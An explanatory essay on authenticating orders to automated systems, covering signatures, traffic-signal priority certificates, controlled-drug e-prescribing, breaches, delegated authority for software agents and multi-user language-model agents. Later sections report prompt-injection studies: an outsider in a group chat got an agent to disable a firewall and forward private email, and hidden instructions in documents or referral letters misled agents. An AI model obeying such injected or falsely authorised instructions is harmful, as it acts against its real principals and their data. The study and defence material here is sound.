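- **Checking:** 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5 when divided by 33. That matches the hash.

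If somebody changes "northbound" to "southbound" and the hash becomes 6, the old signature still gives 5 and the check fails. With numbers this small, a forger could try every possible signature and find that 30 works. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, so trying every signature is hopeless.

A valid signature shows that someone used the key to sign the order, and that the order hasn't changed since. It doesn't stop a thief from recording the order and sending it again, which is called a replay. To prevent this, the sender adds details to the order before signing it. For example, the order might state that it is for junction 14 only, was sent at 08:30:05, expires ten seconds later and has the one-time number 4411. If a thief replays it at 08:30:30, junction 14 rejects it because it has expired. If the thief replays it at 08:30:09, before it expires, the junction rejects it because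 it has already received number 4411. Junction 15 ignores the order because it is addressed to junction 14. The thief can't change any of these details without making the signature invalid.

Timestamps work only if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. The receiver can avoid relying on clocks by sending a random number for the sender to sign along with the order, but this requires an extra exchange of messages. A password has neither protection, because it is the same every time.

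### An emergency vehicle asks for green

Older equipment often makes no such check. Many junctions respond to a strobe light on the approaching vehicle that flashes about 14 times a second, and private drivers bought their own strobes until Congress made unauthorised use a federal crime in 2005. *Connected Vehicle Roadside Equipment --> ITS Roadway Equipment*, a page from the US reference architecture for connected transport, says that an unauthorised sender of radio requests could bring a city's traffic to a standstill. It also says that eavesdropping is not a concern, since a siren already announces the request.

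NIST doesn't explicitly cover machines that identify themselves to other machines, so vehicles use a separate standard, IEEE 1609.2. A fire engine's request goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer installs an initial key pair in the vehicle's radio unit.
2. When the vehicle enters service, the unit creates a new key pair and sends a signed request with the public key and the permissions it needs. As *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) explains, a certificate authority replies with an enrolment certificate, a signed record that ties the key to the unit.
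3. The unit doesn't sign road messages with that certificate. It uses it to request another, called an authorisation certificate, for that purpose. *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (2026) describes the same two stages in the US, European and Chinese schemes.
4. The authorisation certificate contains a code for each application the vehicle may use and, optionally, narrower permissions within it, according to SAE's *Service Specific Permissions and Security Guidelines for Connected Vehicle Applications*, from a body that sets vehicle standards.
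5. Near a junction that advertises the service, the unit signs and sends a request for green. SAE's *Minimum Requirements to Support Traffic Signal Priority and Preemption* (2025) specifies this message and the junction's reply, so that one vehicle can use equipment across the country.
6. The roadside unit checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate, that it is in date and nobody has revoked it, that the signature fits, that the message is recent, and that the permissions cover an emergency green.
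7. The controller ends the conflicting greens safely, gives the fire engine its green and afterwards returns to normal operation.

A bus with a valid certificate can pass every check in step 6 except the last. The Virginia city that gives priority to fire trucks but not ambulances could use that last check to apply its decision. Such decisions are less obvious than they look, since *Emergency Vehicle OBE --> Connected Vehicle Roadside Equipment*, from the same US architecture, counts tow trucks among emergency vehicles. ETSI, a European standards body, documents that the message format also allows unsigned content, so a city has to set its equipment to refuse unsigned requests. The certificate also belongs to the vehicle rather than the crew, so a thief who steals a fire engine gets its certificate too.

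Ordinary cars need more privacy. They broadcast their position and speed several times a second, and a fixed certificate would let anyone with a few receivers follow a driver around town. Each car therefore signs with short-lived certificates under changing pseudonyms, as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes. In the US design, a car typically has 20 certificates that are valid for the same week and switches between them. A receiver learns that an enrolled vehicle sent the message, but not which one. (A valid sender can still report a false position, which is a problem with data rather than identity.)

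Pseudonyms make revocation harder, because a list of every revoked car's certificates would be enormous. The US design instead assigns each car a secret number that changes weekly, with each new number being the hash of the previous one. The car's certificates for that week contain values computed from the number. To revoke the car, the authority publishes its current number, which lets receivers compute the values for this week and all later weeks and reject those certificates. They can't reverse the hash, so the car's earlier journeys stay private. Two bodies each generate half of the secret so that neither can track a car alone. But a roadside unit that hasn't received the latest list will continue to accept a revoked vehicle.

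All of these checks have to finish before the vehicle arrives. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) connected a driving simulator to real roadside hardware to find out when the checks finish in time. The system identified vehicles by a registered hardware address and a software fingerprint instead of a 1609.2 certificate. It also required recent evidence that nobody had tampered with the roadside unit, since a compromised unit could approve anyone. The study left out stolen and replayed credentials, so it tests timing rather than resistance to impostors.

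The time available is at most the ambulance's distance divided by its speed. An ambulance 150 metres away at 15 metres a second leaves ten seconds, some of which the controller needs to clear other traffic. Nikou and colleagues refused a request if the decision came too late, or if the evidence about the roadside unit was older than the time available. If the unit was last checked for tampering 12 seconds ago, this ambulance doesn't get a green light, even if the decision takes only a tenth of a second.

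On the measured hardware, about three quarters of the combinations of distance, speed and evidence age allowed a valid decision. All the refusals came from old evidence. This is partly a result of the rule, because evidence gathered before a request is always older than the time taken to decide, so any late decision also counts as stale. Changing how often the unit renews its evidence mattered about as much as making decisions five times slower, and a city can change that interval without buying anything.

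### A doctor prescribes an opioid

US rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids, set some of the strictest checks on any routine order. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued them in the Federal Register (2010). *EPCS* (2023), a paper from Imprivata, which sells login systems, quotes the DEA as aiming to stop anyone without a DEA registration from creating or altering prescriptions, and to ensure that a prescriber couldn't later deny having issued one.

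When a doctor joins a small clinic, for example, an approved organisation first checks the doctor's identity and issues a two-factor credential. The DEA accepts any two of a password, a biometric and a separate physical device. The credential proves who the doctor is but doesn't yet permit any prescriptions.

A doctor's permission to prescribe is granted separately. Enterprise Health's *Prescriber Responsibilities & Transmission Requirements*, a software company's guide to the rules, says the clinic must name at least two people to manage access, one of them a registered prescriber with a two-factor credential. One of the two confirms that the new doctor's DEA registration and state licence are current. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, the prescribing software must then require two people to set or change the permission. Hospitals may check identities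 themselves, but they must divide the work further. The eCFR's *Requirements for establishing logical access control* says the unit that checks identities must draw up the list of permitted prescribers, and two individuals must approve it before it goes to a different unit.

A nurse may prepare the prescription. The doctor reviews the patient, drug and quantity on the screen and enters both factors, which counts as signing. The software then adds a digital signature to the record so that later changes can be detected. Someone at the clinic must withdraw the doctor's permission to sign on the day they discover that the doctor has lost the device or the registration has lapsed.

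The licence check is the part of this most useful to other systems, because it compares the table of permissions with the doctor's legal authority, which most logins never do. It would have detected that a surgeon had lost a licence, but not necessarily that one had moved to another hospital on Monday.

### Matching the check to the order

If every order needed that procedure, a hospital would stop working. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* tells organisations to consider each group of users separately and ask what an intruder could do with that group's permissions. The assessment includes harm to people who never log in, such as those who drink the water from a treatment plant. In an example from NIST's federation volume, a level 2 login might be enough to view a dam's status, but changing the flow would require level 3.

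For orders to an optimising system, it makes sense to ask as well how easily somebody can undo the result. Applied to traffic signals and patient ranking, the reasoning gives roughly this:

| Order | Harm from an impostor | Can anyone undo it? | Enrolment and login | Extra check at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a junction's public status | Almost none | Nothing to undo | None | None |
| View a patient's score | Loss of privacy | No | IAL2, AAL2 | Log who looked |
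| Request priority for a bus | Short delays | Yes, within minutes | Vehicle certificate | Limit on repeated requests |
| Request an emergency green | Delays, and disruption across the city if repeated | Yes, unless it causes a crash | Vehicle certificate with emergency permission | Automatic comparison with dispatch records |
| Move one patient up the list | Another patient waits, perhaps dangerously | Only until the harm occurs | IAL2, AAL2 | Stated reason, visible to the ward |
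| Raise a ward's alert threshold | Staff miss patients who are getting worse | The setting, but not the missed patients | IAL2, AAL3 | Fresh login and a second person |
| Change the objective or install a new model | Everyone the system serves | The setting, but not its effects | IAL3, AAL3 | Fresh login, two people, a trial period and a quick way back |

The orders near the bottom can do far more damage than a fire engine's request, though they look less urgent. Suppose a false emergency green delays 40 people by a minute each, while an impostor changes the objective at 500 junctions. If each junction makes 8,640 decisions a day, and each decision adds ten seconds to travellers' combined delay, then after three days the total is 500 × 8,640 × 3 × 10 = 129.6 million seconds, or 36,000 hours. That equals the delay from 54,000 false greens. Noticing the change within an hour would limit the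 delay to 500 hours, so an alarm that tells several people whenever the objective changes may help as much as a stronger login.

### Approval of grave orders

The person at the keyboard may not be the one who logged in hours earlier. NIST limits a level 3 session to 12 hours and recommends ending it after 15 minutes without activity, but an intruder needs only a few seconds to change an objective. The system can therefore require a fresh or stronger login before accepting a grave order. NIST calls this step-up authentication when the new login raises the level. Requiring a deliberate action, such as pressing a button on a security key, makes it harder for malicious software to use the key unnoticed.

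What the person is approving also matters. European payment rules tie the approval code for an online transfer to the amount and the payee, so a thief can't use it for a different transfer. A hospital could do the same by showing the order "raise the threshold on ward 6 from 10% to 15%" on a separate device and having the analyst's key sign that order instead of a general login.

Approval by two people protects against a stolen credential and against a single dishonest or careless employee. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each person's credential in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both is 0.01%. But the thefts may not be independent. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, describes how attackers in 2020 compromised a widely used login service and forged signed statements of identity, which got them past the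 second factor at thousands of organisations. An attacker who can forge these statements can log in as both approvers. A second approver also adds little protection if they click "yes" without reading the request.

Requiring two named people also makes it harder to act. If each is reachable 90% of the time, both are reachable only 81% of the time. Allowing any two of five people raises that to 99.95%, although it gives a thief more people to steal from.

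### Where checks have failed

The best-known recent failures mostly involved a missing or badly managed check, rather than a broken signature method.

In April 2025, pedestrian buttons in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City, California, began playing imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. A few days later, buttons in Seattle played imitations of Jeff Bezos. Palo Alto found 12 affected junctions and turned off the voice feature. The lights still worked, but blind pedestrians rely on the spoken messages. Technicians set up buttons of this type from a phone over Bluetooth, and security researchers had pointed out that the factory passcode was 1234. If a city never changes a passcode like that, anyone who knows it can give the device orders, and even a complete log can't show who gave them.

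The breach at Change Healthcare in 2024 did far more harm. The company handles insurance claims and payments for much of US healthcare, including many pharmacies. Andrew Witty, then the chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that criminals used stolen credentials on 12 February to enter a remote-access portal that didn't require a second factor. They moved through the company's systems, copied data and launched ransomware nine days later. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 74% of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care. The breach exposed the data of about 190 million people. If the portal had required a second factor, a stolen password alone wouldn't have opened it, though a determined attacker might still have got in. The breach illustrates why an organisation should base the strength of a login check on what an intruder could reach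 after logging in.

Attackers can also skip the login by forging a token. Most systems issue this signed piece of data once a user has logged in, and it stands in for the login on later requests. *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens* (gHale, 2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used one stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The signatures were mathematically valid. According to Mascellino, the key was for consumer accounts, and faulty checks let its signatures work in business and government systems as well.

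NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, responded with final guidance on 15 September 2026. It limits access tokens to one hour and requires each to specify which service it is for. High-impact systems should replace their signing keys at least every 90 days and keep them in hardware or isolated storage. Cloud providers must protect the keys, while their customers remain responsible for access policies and reviewing permissions (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*). The guidance is voluntary. It covers tokens used by AI agents, but leaves what those agents may do on someone's behalf to later guidelines.

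A one-hour limit is most useful against an intruder who wants to stay, but it does little against one who wants to change a single setting. This is another reason to require a fresh check before grave orders. A stolen key can also cost a lot of money quickly. Infosecurity Magazine reported that attackers stole a software access key from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and used up $600,000 of AI credits. Claims to official authority evidently need checking as carefully as passwords do. In September 2026, the same magazine reported that Revolut, a financial company, had confirmed a data breach through fake government requests.

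### Delay, lockout and privacy

Stronger checks also turn away some legitimate users. Suppose a city's emergency crews request green lights 20,000 times a year, and the city starts requiring drivers to enter a code. If the code fails once in 200 attempts, crews will wait at a red light 100 times a year. Unless false requests are common, the code would probably do more harm than good, which is why the table lists an automatic check for emergency vehicles. On a hospital ward, a 15-minute timeout can mean dozens of logins in a shift, which tempts staff to leave screens open or share a card. NIST concedes that technical controls can rarely prevent deliberate sharing. Some hospitals allow emergency access without the usual checks, which requires separate rules.

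Enrolment can exclude people too. Someone who has recently changed their name, or is homeless, may lack the usual documents. NIST provides for trained referees to judge such cases and for other people to vouch for the applicant. It also requires agencies to assess how many legitimate users its controls would lock out or drive away, and lets them adjust the controls if they document why.

Identity checks reduce privacy. Enrolment collects documents and fingerprints, which then need protecting, and logs of who ordered what can reveal where staff were all day. Protecting privacy can in turn weaken the check. A car given 20 valid certificates to protect its privacy could use them all at once and appear to a signal controller as 20 cars in a queue. Each message would have a genuine signature from an enrolled vehicle, and the roadside unit couldn't tell that they all came from the same car.

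## How does authority pass from a person through a software agent?

When a software agent logs in with its user's password, the two look like a single user. Suppose a radiologist, Dr Lind, gives her login to a language-model agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools such as email, databases or ordering systems. The next morning, the hospital finds a scan order for the wrong patient, entered under her name at 02:40. The hospital can't tell from the log whether she or the agent placed the order.

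NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* says people now routinely share logins with agents. Services often can't distinguish agents from their users, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. Besides muddling the log, sharing a login gives the agent all of Dr Lind's permissions when it needs one or two, and the hospital can't shut the agent out without locking her out too.

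*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of the harm that can result when a portal mistakes an agent for its user. A physician's agent, which can process only text, logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as the physician and opens every record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had been able to identify the agent as text-only software, it could have flagged the video for a person to watch.

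### Acting on behalf of someone

South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. They propose a signed credential that contains all of this, along with details of the agent's abilities. It extends OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. In a hospital, the process could work like this:

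1. The hospital registers the agent and gives it a key of its own.
2. Dr Lind logs in and tells the agent what she wants.
3. The agent asks the hospital's identity server for permission to do it. The server checks that Dr Lind may order scans and that the hospital lets this agent act for her. It may also ask her to confirm.
4. The server issues a signed token that identifies both Dr Lind and the agent, lists what the agent may do, and expires within minutes.
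5. The agent sends the token to the ordering system with a fresh signature from its own key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it.
6. The ordering system checks everything and records both names.

Dr Lind can withdraw the permission before the token expires. This works only if the ordering system checks with the identity server that the token is still valid, because the agent's copy doesn't change.

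South reports that OAuth works well when one organisation runs all the systems and the user is present. It may fall short when an agent works across organisations or continues after the user has left. A long task can outlast its token, and renewing the token automatically can restore the long-lived access that expiry was meant to prevent. Some agents avoid tokens by operating a screen as a person would, so the ordering system receives clicks from Dr Lind's session.

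The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting language models to tools, originally had no authentication. It later adopted OAuth, along with a method that let any program register itself. South criticises this method for creating large numbers of anonymous clients. When a tool has to log in to another service for the agent, developers often write their own solution because the protocol hasn't fully standardised that step.

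### Why permissions should only narrow

Suppose a hospital allows doctors and its scheduling agent to order scans, but not receptionists. If a receptionist asks the agent to order a scan and the hospital checks only the agent's permission, the order will go through. Computer scientists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them.

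The remedy is to allow only what every party in the chain may do:

permitted actions = person's permissions ∩ first agent's grant ∩ second agent's grant

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both". Dr Lind may order any scan for her patients. If she lets an agent order one chest scan and it passes the task to a second agent, the second agent can't order an abdominal scan, even though Dr Lind could. The receptionist may not order scans, so an agent acting for the receptionist can't order any either.

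Cryptography can enforce this without a call to the identity server at every step. One method is the macaroon, a type of token that researchers, mostly at Google, published in 2014. The server computes a code from a secret and the original permission. To narrow the permission, an agent adds a line such as "patient 4471 only", computes a new code from the old code and the new line, and replaces the old code with the new one before passing the token on. The next agent can add another line but can't remove one, because it would need the earlier code and can't work backwards to find it. The server knows the secret, so it can check the final code by repeating the calculation.

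*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent systems that use such tokens. In some of them, a model reads the task and selects the initial permission. The cryptography guarantees that later agents can't widen that permission, but it can't correct an initial permission that the model made too wide.

### A follow-up scan through two agents

At 14:02, Dr Lind sees a small nodule in the lung of patient 4471. She asks her reporting agent to order a follow-up chest CT scan in March. The reporting agent doesn't handle appointments, so it calls a scheduling agent and exchanges its own token for a narrower one:

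| | Reporting agent's token | Scheduling agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Dr Lind | Dr Lind |
| Current agent | Reporting agent | Scheduling agent |
| Earlier agent | None | Reporting agent |
| Patient | 4471 | 4471 |
| Permission | Read the report and order one chest CT | Order one chest CT |
| Scan date | 1–31 March | 1–31 March |
| Expires | 14:17 | 14:10 |

At 14:04, the scheduling agent finds a slot on 9 March and sends the order to the hospital system, which checks five things.

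The system first looks up the person. If Dr Lind left the hospital on Monday, the system rejects the order, provided it checks current staff records instead of relying on the token. Next it checks that the agent is registered and that the signature comes from the scheduling agent's key, which catches a stolen token. It then compares the patient numbers, which catches an order for patient 4417, and the action, which catches an abdominal scan. Comparing the action also catches a second chest scan if the system has recorded that the first one used up the permission. Finally, it checks the times and rejects a scan date in January or an order that a network fault has delayed until 14:30, by which time Dr Lind may have learned that a colleague had already booked the scan.

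The earlier agent in the chain does not affect these checks. The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, published in 2020, allows a token to list earlier agents for investigators to use, but requires receiving systems to ignore them when deciding whether to grant access. If the hospital learns that someone has taken over the reporting agent, the identity server has to refuse the exchange before the scheduling agent gets a token.

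### Looking authority up in the organisation's own record

A token describes what was true when the server issued it. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose checking authority again when the agent acts. They work for ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment software, and their protocol deals mainly with payments. An organisation using the protocol keeps a versioned record of who may act, for what purpose, up to what limit and for how long. The agent has no authority of its own and uses a grant from a person, whose authority the system looks up each time.

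When an agent proposes a payment, the system writes out the details in a fixed format and computes a hash of them. It checks the record, reserves the money against the relevant limit and, if necessary, asks people to approve that exact hash. It then issues a credential that works once, for that payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes. Before any money moves, the payment system recomputes the hash from the instruction it received. The payment goes through only if ten conditions all hold.

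Blackburn and colleagues illustrate this with Jane, a finance director who may approve payments up to $100,000, though those above $25,000 also need a second approver. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a $3,800 invoice without her involvement. Later, when $5,000 of the monthly allowance remains, two requests for $4,000 each arrive together. If each were checked against the balance separately, both would pass and the agent would spend $8,000. The protocol reserves $4,000 for one request and refuses the other because only $1,000 is left.

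Like the European payment codes, the hash protects transfers that involve no agent. If a fraudster changes a supplier's bank account after the first person approves a $60,000 transfer, that approval no longer applies. For Dr Lind's order, a hospital could hash the patient, body part and date, and reserve one scan.

Somebody still has to keep the record up to date, and Blackburn and colleagues list late or incorrect data among the remaining risks. Copies of the record can also go out of date, so the protocol accepts a copy only within a time limit that depends on the risk, and requires a live check for large payments or new payees. *Provable Authority* presents a vendor's design without measurements of speed or resistance to attack, and existing payment networks need an adapter to use it. Even so, the design seems right to separate granting authority from checking whether the grant still holds.

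### Limits that get lost along the way

Zhou and Zhang describe a failure in which every component works correctly. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this properly, but then issues a credential that permits sending email in general. The mail server finds the credential valid, and the agent can now write to Bob. The same would happen if a hospital turned "one chest CT for patient 4471 in March" into "may create orders". To prevent it, the following must hold:

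actions the credentials allow ⊆ actions the person approved

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Engineers can check this mechanically only if they can describe precisely what each tool does, and those descriptions go out of date. For example, a scheduling tool may start forwarding patient data to an outside company while keeping the same name and inputs.

Narrowing each token doesn't enforce a limit that several agents share either. Suppose the reporting agent asks two scheduling agents, at different sites, to find a slot, and gives each permission to order one scan. Both can stay within their permissions and the patient still ends up with two scans. A shared reservation would prevent this, though retries complicate it. If an order times out, the sender can't tell whether it went through. Conventional software can repeat the request with the same identifier,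 which lets the receiving system discard the duplicate. An agent may rephrase the request, split it up or switch to a different tool, so the repeat looks new. Withdrawing the permission blocks the retry but doesn't show whether the first order went through.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it decides to do the job. It might summarise records on the hospital's own computers or send them to an outside service. The second plan may require only permissions it needs, but still more than the first. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to compare plans before anyone grants permissions. They also point out that an agent can complete a test run without using its excess permissions, so developers who only watch what it does will not notice them.

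An agent that serves a group is harder still, and according to South, no popular protocol supports one. Suppose a radiologist, a nurse and a student share a chat with an agent, and only the radiologist may read a patient's psychiatric notes. If the agent uses the permissions of whoever asks, it could show all three the notes when it answers the radiologist. If it uses only the permissions they have in common, the radiologist can do no more through the agent than the student can. If it combines everyone's permissions, the student can use it to read the notes. A better rule might let the agent do whatever the asker may do, but post only what everyone in the chat may read. Zhou and Zhang already treat reading a document and passing it on as separate permissions, but the agent would also need an up-to-date list of who is in the chat.

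### Where the standards stand

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out NIST's plans for a demonstration project. The paper is mostly questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation and how to tie an agent to a human. NIST took comments until 2 April and intends the project to produce a practical guide with examples built from commercial products. The first phase covers agents within an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. That phase would include a hospital's own scheduling agent, but probably not a patient's personal AI assistant.

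Some of the comments came from companies with products to sell. SpruceID, which works on digital credentials, asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with credentials that carry their own permissions. 1Password, a password-management company, argued in *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) that agent identity is a set of separate problems, such as enrolment and authentication, and needs more than one solution.

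People in the field disagree about whether extending existing standards is enough. Kalyanasundaram (2026), of the software company WSO2, argues for extending them because engineers have spent twenty years making them secure. In its reply to NIST's August post, the security company Hushmesh argued that agents need a new foundation. In its view, anyone who deals with an agent also has to trust the operator's staff, keys and infrastructure, and this hidden trust accumulates as agents from different organisations work together. For a single hospital, extending OAuth looks sufficient. Hushmesh's case is stronger when a chain of agents crosses several organisations, which is also where South finds OAuth weakest.

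NIST favours building on existing standards, which its August post says already suit many uses of agents. The post also warns against long-lived keys. Consumer agents are harder, because a business has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. Practice lags behind this guidance. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that the identity systems agents depend on are still maturing. In August, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the US government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies.

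### What agency law adds

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the US legal rules for when one person has authority to act for another. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take the action. This includes implied authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to the task.

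Tokens handle implied authority badly. If patient 4471 needs an interpreter, a human assistant who books the scan would normally have implied authority to book the interpreter too. A software agent with a token for one chest CT can't make that second booking. The hospital could issue a token for "anything the scan requires", but software would then have to judge what the scan requires, and the limit would lose much of its value.

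The law also protects outsiders by allowing an agent to bind a principal without actual authority, if the principal's own conduct led the outsider to reasonably believe the agent had it. This apparent authority can continue after the principal dismisses the agent, until the outsider has reason to know of the dismissal. A hospital may be in a similar position if it withdraws a valid token but is slow to announce the withdrawal, and an outside scanning centre relies on the token.

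A token contains nothing equivalent to a human agent's duty of loyalty. Suppose the scheduling agent comes from a company that owns a scanning centre, and it books patient 4471 there although the hospital has an earlier slot. The order passes all five checks. A human assistant who did this for a secret commission would breach the duty to act for the principal's benefit. Dr Lind could restrict the token to the hospital's own scanners, but she can't list every way an agent might favour somebody else.

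The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, because a program isn't a legal person and can't owe anyone loyalty. Any such duty has to fall on a person or a company. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, in a case about misleading advice rather than agency. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the tribunal held the airline liable, even though the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. If an agent acts on a doctor's behalf, runs on a hospital's servers and comes from a vendor, a token that identifies only the doctor and the agent omits the hospital and the vendor, and a court might want to hear from both.

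### Permission without intention

Suppose Dr Lind says "four four seven one" and the reporting agent records 4417. It requests a token for patient 4417, who is also under her care. The person, agent, patient, action and time all match, so the hospital books a scan that Dr Lind did not want. The log correctly records that the agent acted for her. The result is the same if an instruction hidden in a referral letter misleads the agent.

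The checks fail here because the identity server's only information about Dr Lind's wishes comes from the agent. South contrasts this with older software, where a button click clearly records the user's choice. An agent has to interpret speech, documents and images, and any mistake it makes happens before the token is created.

If the hospital tied Dr Lind's approval to the exact order, she could notice that it named the wrong patient, but only if she read the screen. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex, and South expects users to face thousands. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in a month and 10 are wrong. If Dr Lind has to review every request and catches only 20% of the errors, she stops 2. If the system asks her about only the 100 riskiest requests, which include 7 of the errors, and she catches 80% of those, she stops 5 or 6. But if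 the system judges risk badly and those 100 requests include only 2 of the errors, she stops 1 or 2, which is no better than if she had reviewed every request.

Approving a plan in advance is another way to reduce the number of requests. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for later steps that carry out the same decision. This approach still depends on Dr Lind understanding what the plan allows. Blackburn and colleagues concede that even approval of an exact transaction can't protect an authorised person who has been deceived about its purpose.

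A narrow token limits the damage when the agent misunderstands Dr Lind. If the token permits only one chest CT and the agent orders it for patient 4417 instead of patient 4471, then 4417 gets an unnecessary scan and 4471 goes without a follow-up until somebody notices. An agent using Dr Lind's own login could change the orders of every patient she treats.

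## Can a language model tell whose order to follow?

A hospital's ordering system can check a token by calculation, but the language model that requests the token has to work out from text who wants what. Suppose a nurse, a student and Dr Lind share a chat with the reporting agent. Dr Lind writes that patient 4471's scan should stay in March, and the student writes that it should move to tomorrow. The chat service has checked everyone's login, but before the model replies, software joins their messages, the agent's standing instructions and any documents the agent has opened into a single sequence of text.

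A database records who made a change in a separate field, which nobody can alter by typing in the notes. A language model reads the sender's name in the same text as the message. The software can put "Dr Lind:" before Dr Lind's message, but a student using the system can type the same words, and so can the author of a referral letter. Anyone can also type "I'm the consultant on call, so please go ahead", so that claim doesn't prove the order came from a consultant.

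Developers mark each stretch of text with a role, which helps a little. The system and developer roles are for whoever built or configured the product, the user role for the person typing, and a tool role for search results and documents. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models through interfaces that offered no separate roles for different users. Software using such interfaces has to put everyone's messages under the one user role, with names written into the text. Training examples also usually contain only one user, and developers typically reduce people's judgements of sample answers to a single score.

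In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) found a case where a message's role seems to have mattered a great deal. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer and its owner's accounts, on a real server. An outsider in a group chat asked the agent to do harmful things, such as turning off the firewall or forwarding a summary of private email. With each of five models, the agent complied in all 15 tests. OpenClaw had given the outsider's messages the same user role as the owner's. Harmful instructions hidden in local documents, which arrived under the tool role, succeeded in 0% to 50% of tests, depending on the model. The chat messages were also more direct, so the role may not explain the whole difference.

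### Ranks for channels rather than people

Developers also train models to give some roles precedence over others. OpenAI (2025) calls this the "chain of command" in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Root rules come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by defaults that a user can change. Tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because a hard safety rule outranks the user. But it should generally insult a user who asks for a "roast", because the user outranks a default policy against abuse.

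Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though not strictly. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation rather than on who they are. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

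Both schemes can settle a conflict between the hospital, which writes the developer's instructions, and Dr Lind, but not one between Dr Lind and the student, who are both users. Anthropic's constitution also lets an operator tell Claude that one user is in charge of, say, a project's design and another of its budget. But the operator has to state this in text, and the model has to apply it to names that are also text.

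Models learn even the ranking of channels from examples, and details that have nothing to do with authority affect how well they follow it. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested conflicts between a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked instruction. Twelve of 13 models followed the higher-ranked one more often when the two were in different languages, and the average gain was 3 percentage points. The relative gain was under 1% for GPT models and about 16% for Mistral models. The effect is small, but a model that responded only to rank wouldn't show it.

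### Twenty-six models with conflicting users

Yang and colleagues invented office workers with authority levels from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. They then gave the 26 models three tasks.

In the first, a model received orders from between two and ten people and a rule to follow the person with higher authority when orders conflicted. For example, the chief executive wants to stop developing a new product and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to carry on and post updates on a personal blog. One score measured whether the model selected the right orders, and another whether it carried them out correctly. The selection score falls when the model accepts an invalid order or refuses a valid one. If four orders are valid and the model accepts five, of which three are valid, it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 4), or 67%.

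In the second task, the model guarded a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and had a list of the people allowed to see it. Some of the others tried to get in by claiming permission they didn't have, by applying pressure or by playing a role. In the third, the model had to find a meeting time that suited everyone who had to attend. These are the scores, in per cent, for four of the strongest models and two older ones:

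| Model | Selected the right orders | Carried out orders correctly | Gave nothing to unauthorised people | Served authorised people | Found a valid meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
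| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

The best models now choose well between orders when someone has told them everyone's rank and the rule for conflicts, but they still make more mistakes carrying orders out when users disagree. GLM-5.3 met 94.2% of the requirements when the orders were compatible and 91.2% when they conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%. The largest drop Yang and colleagues highlight was in Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, which fell from 86% to 62%.

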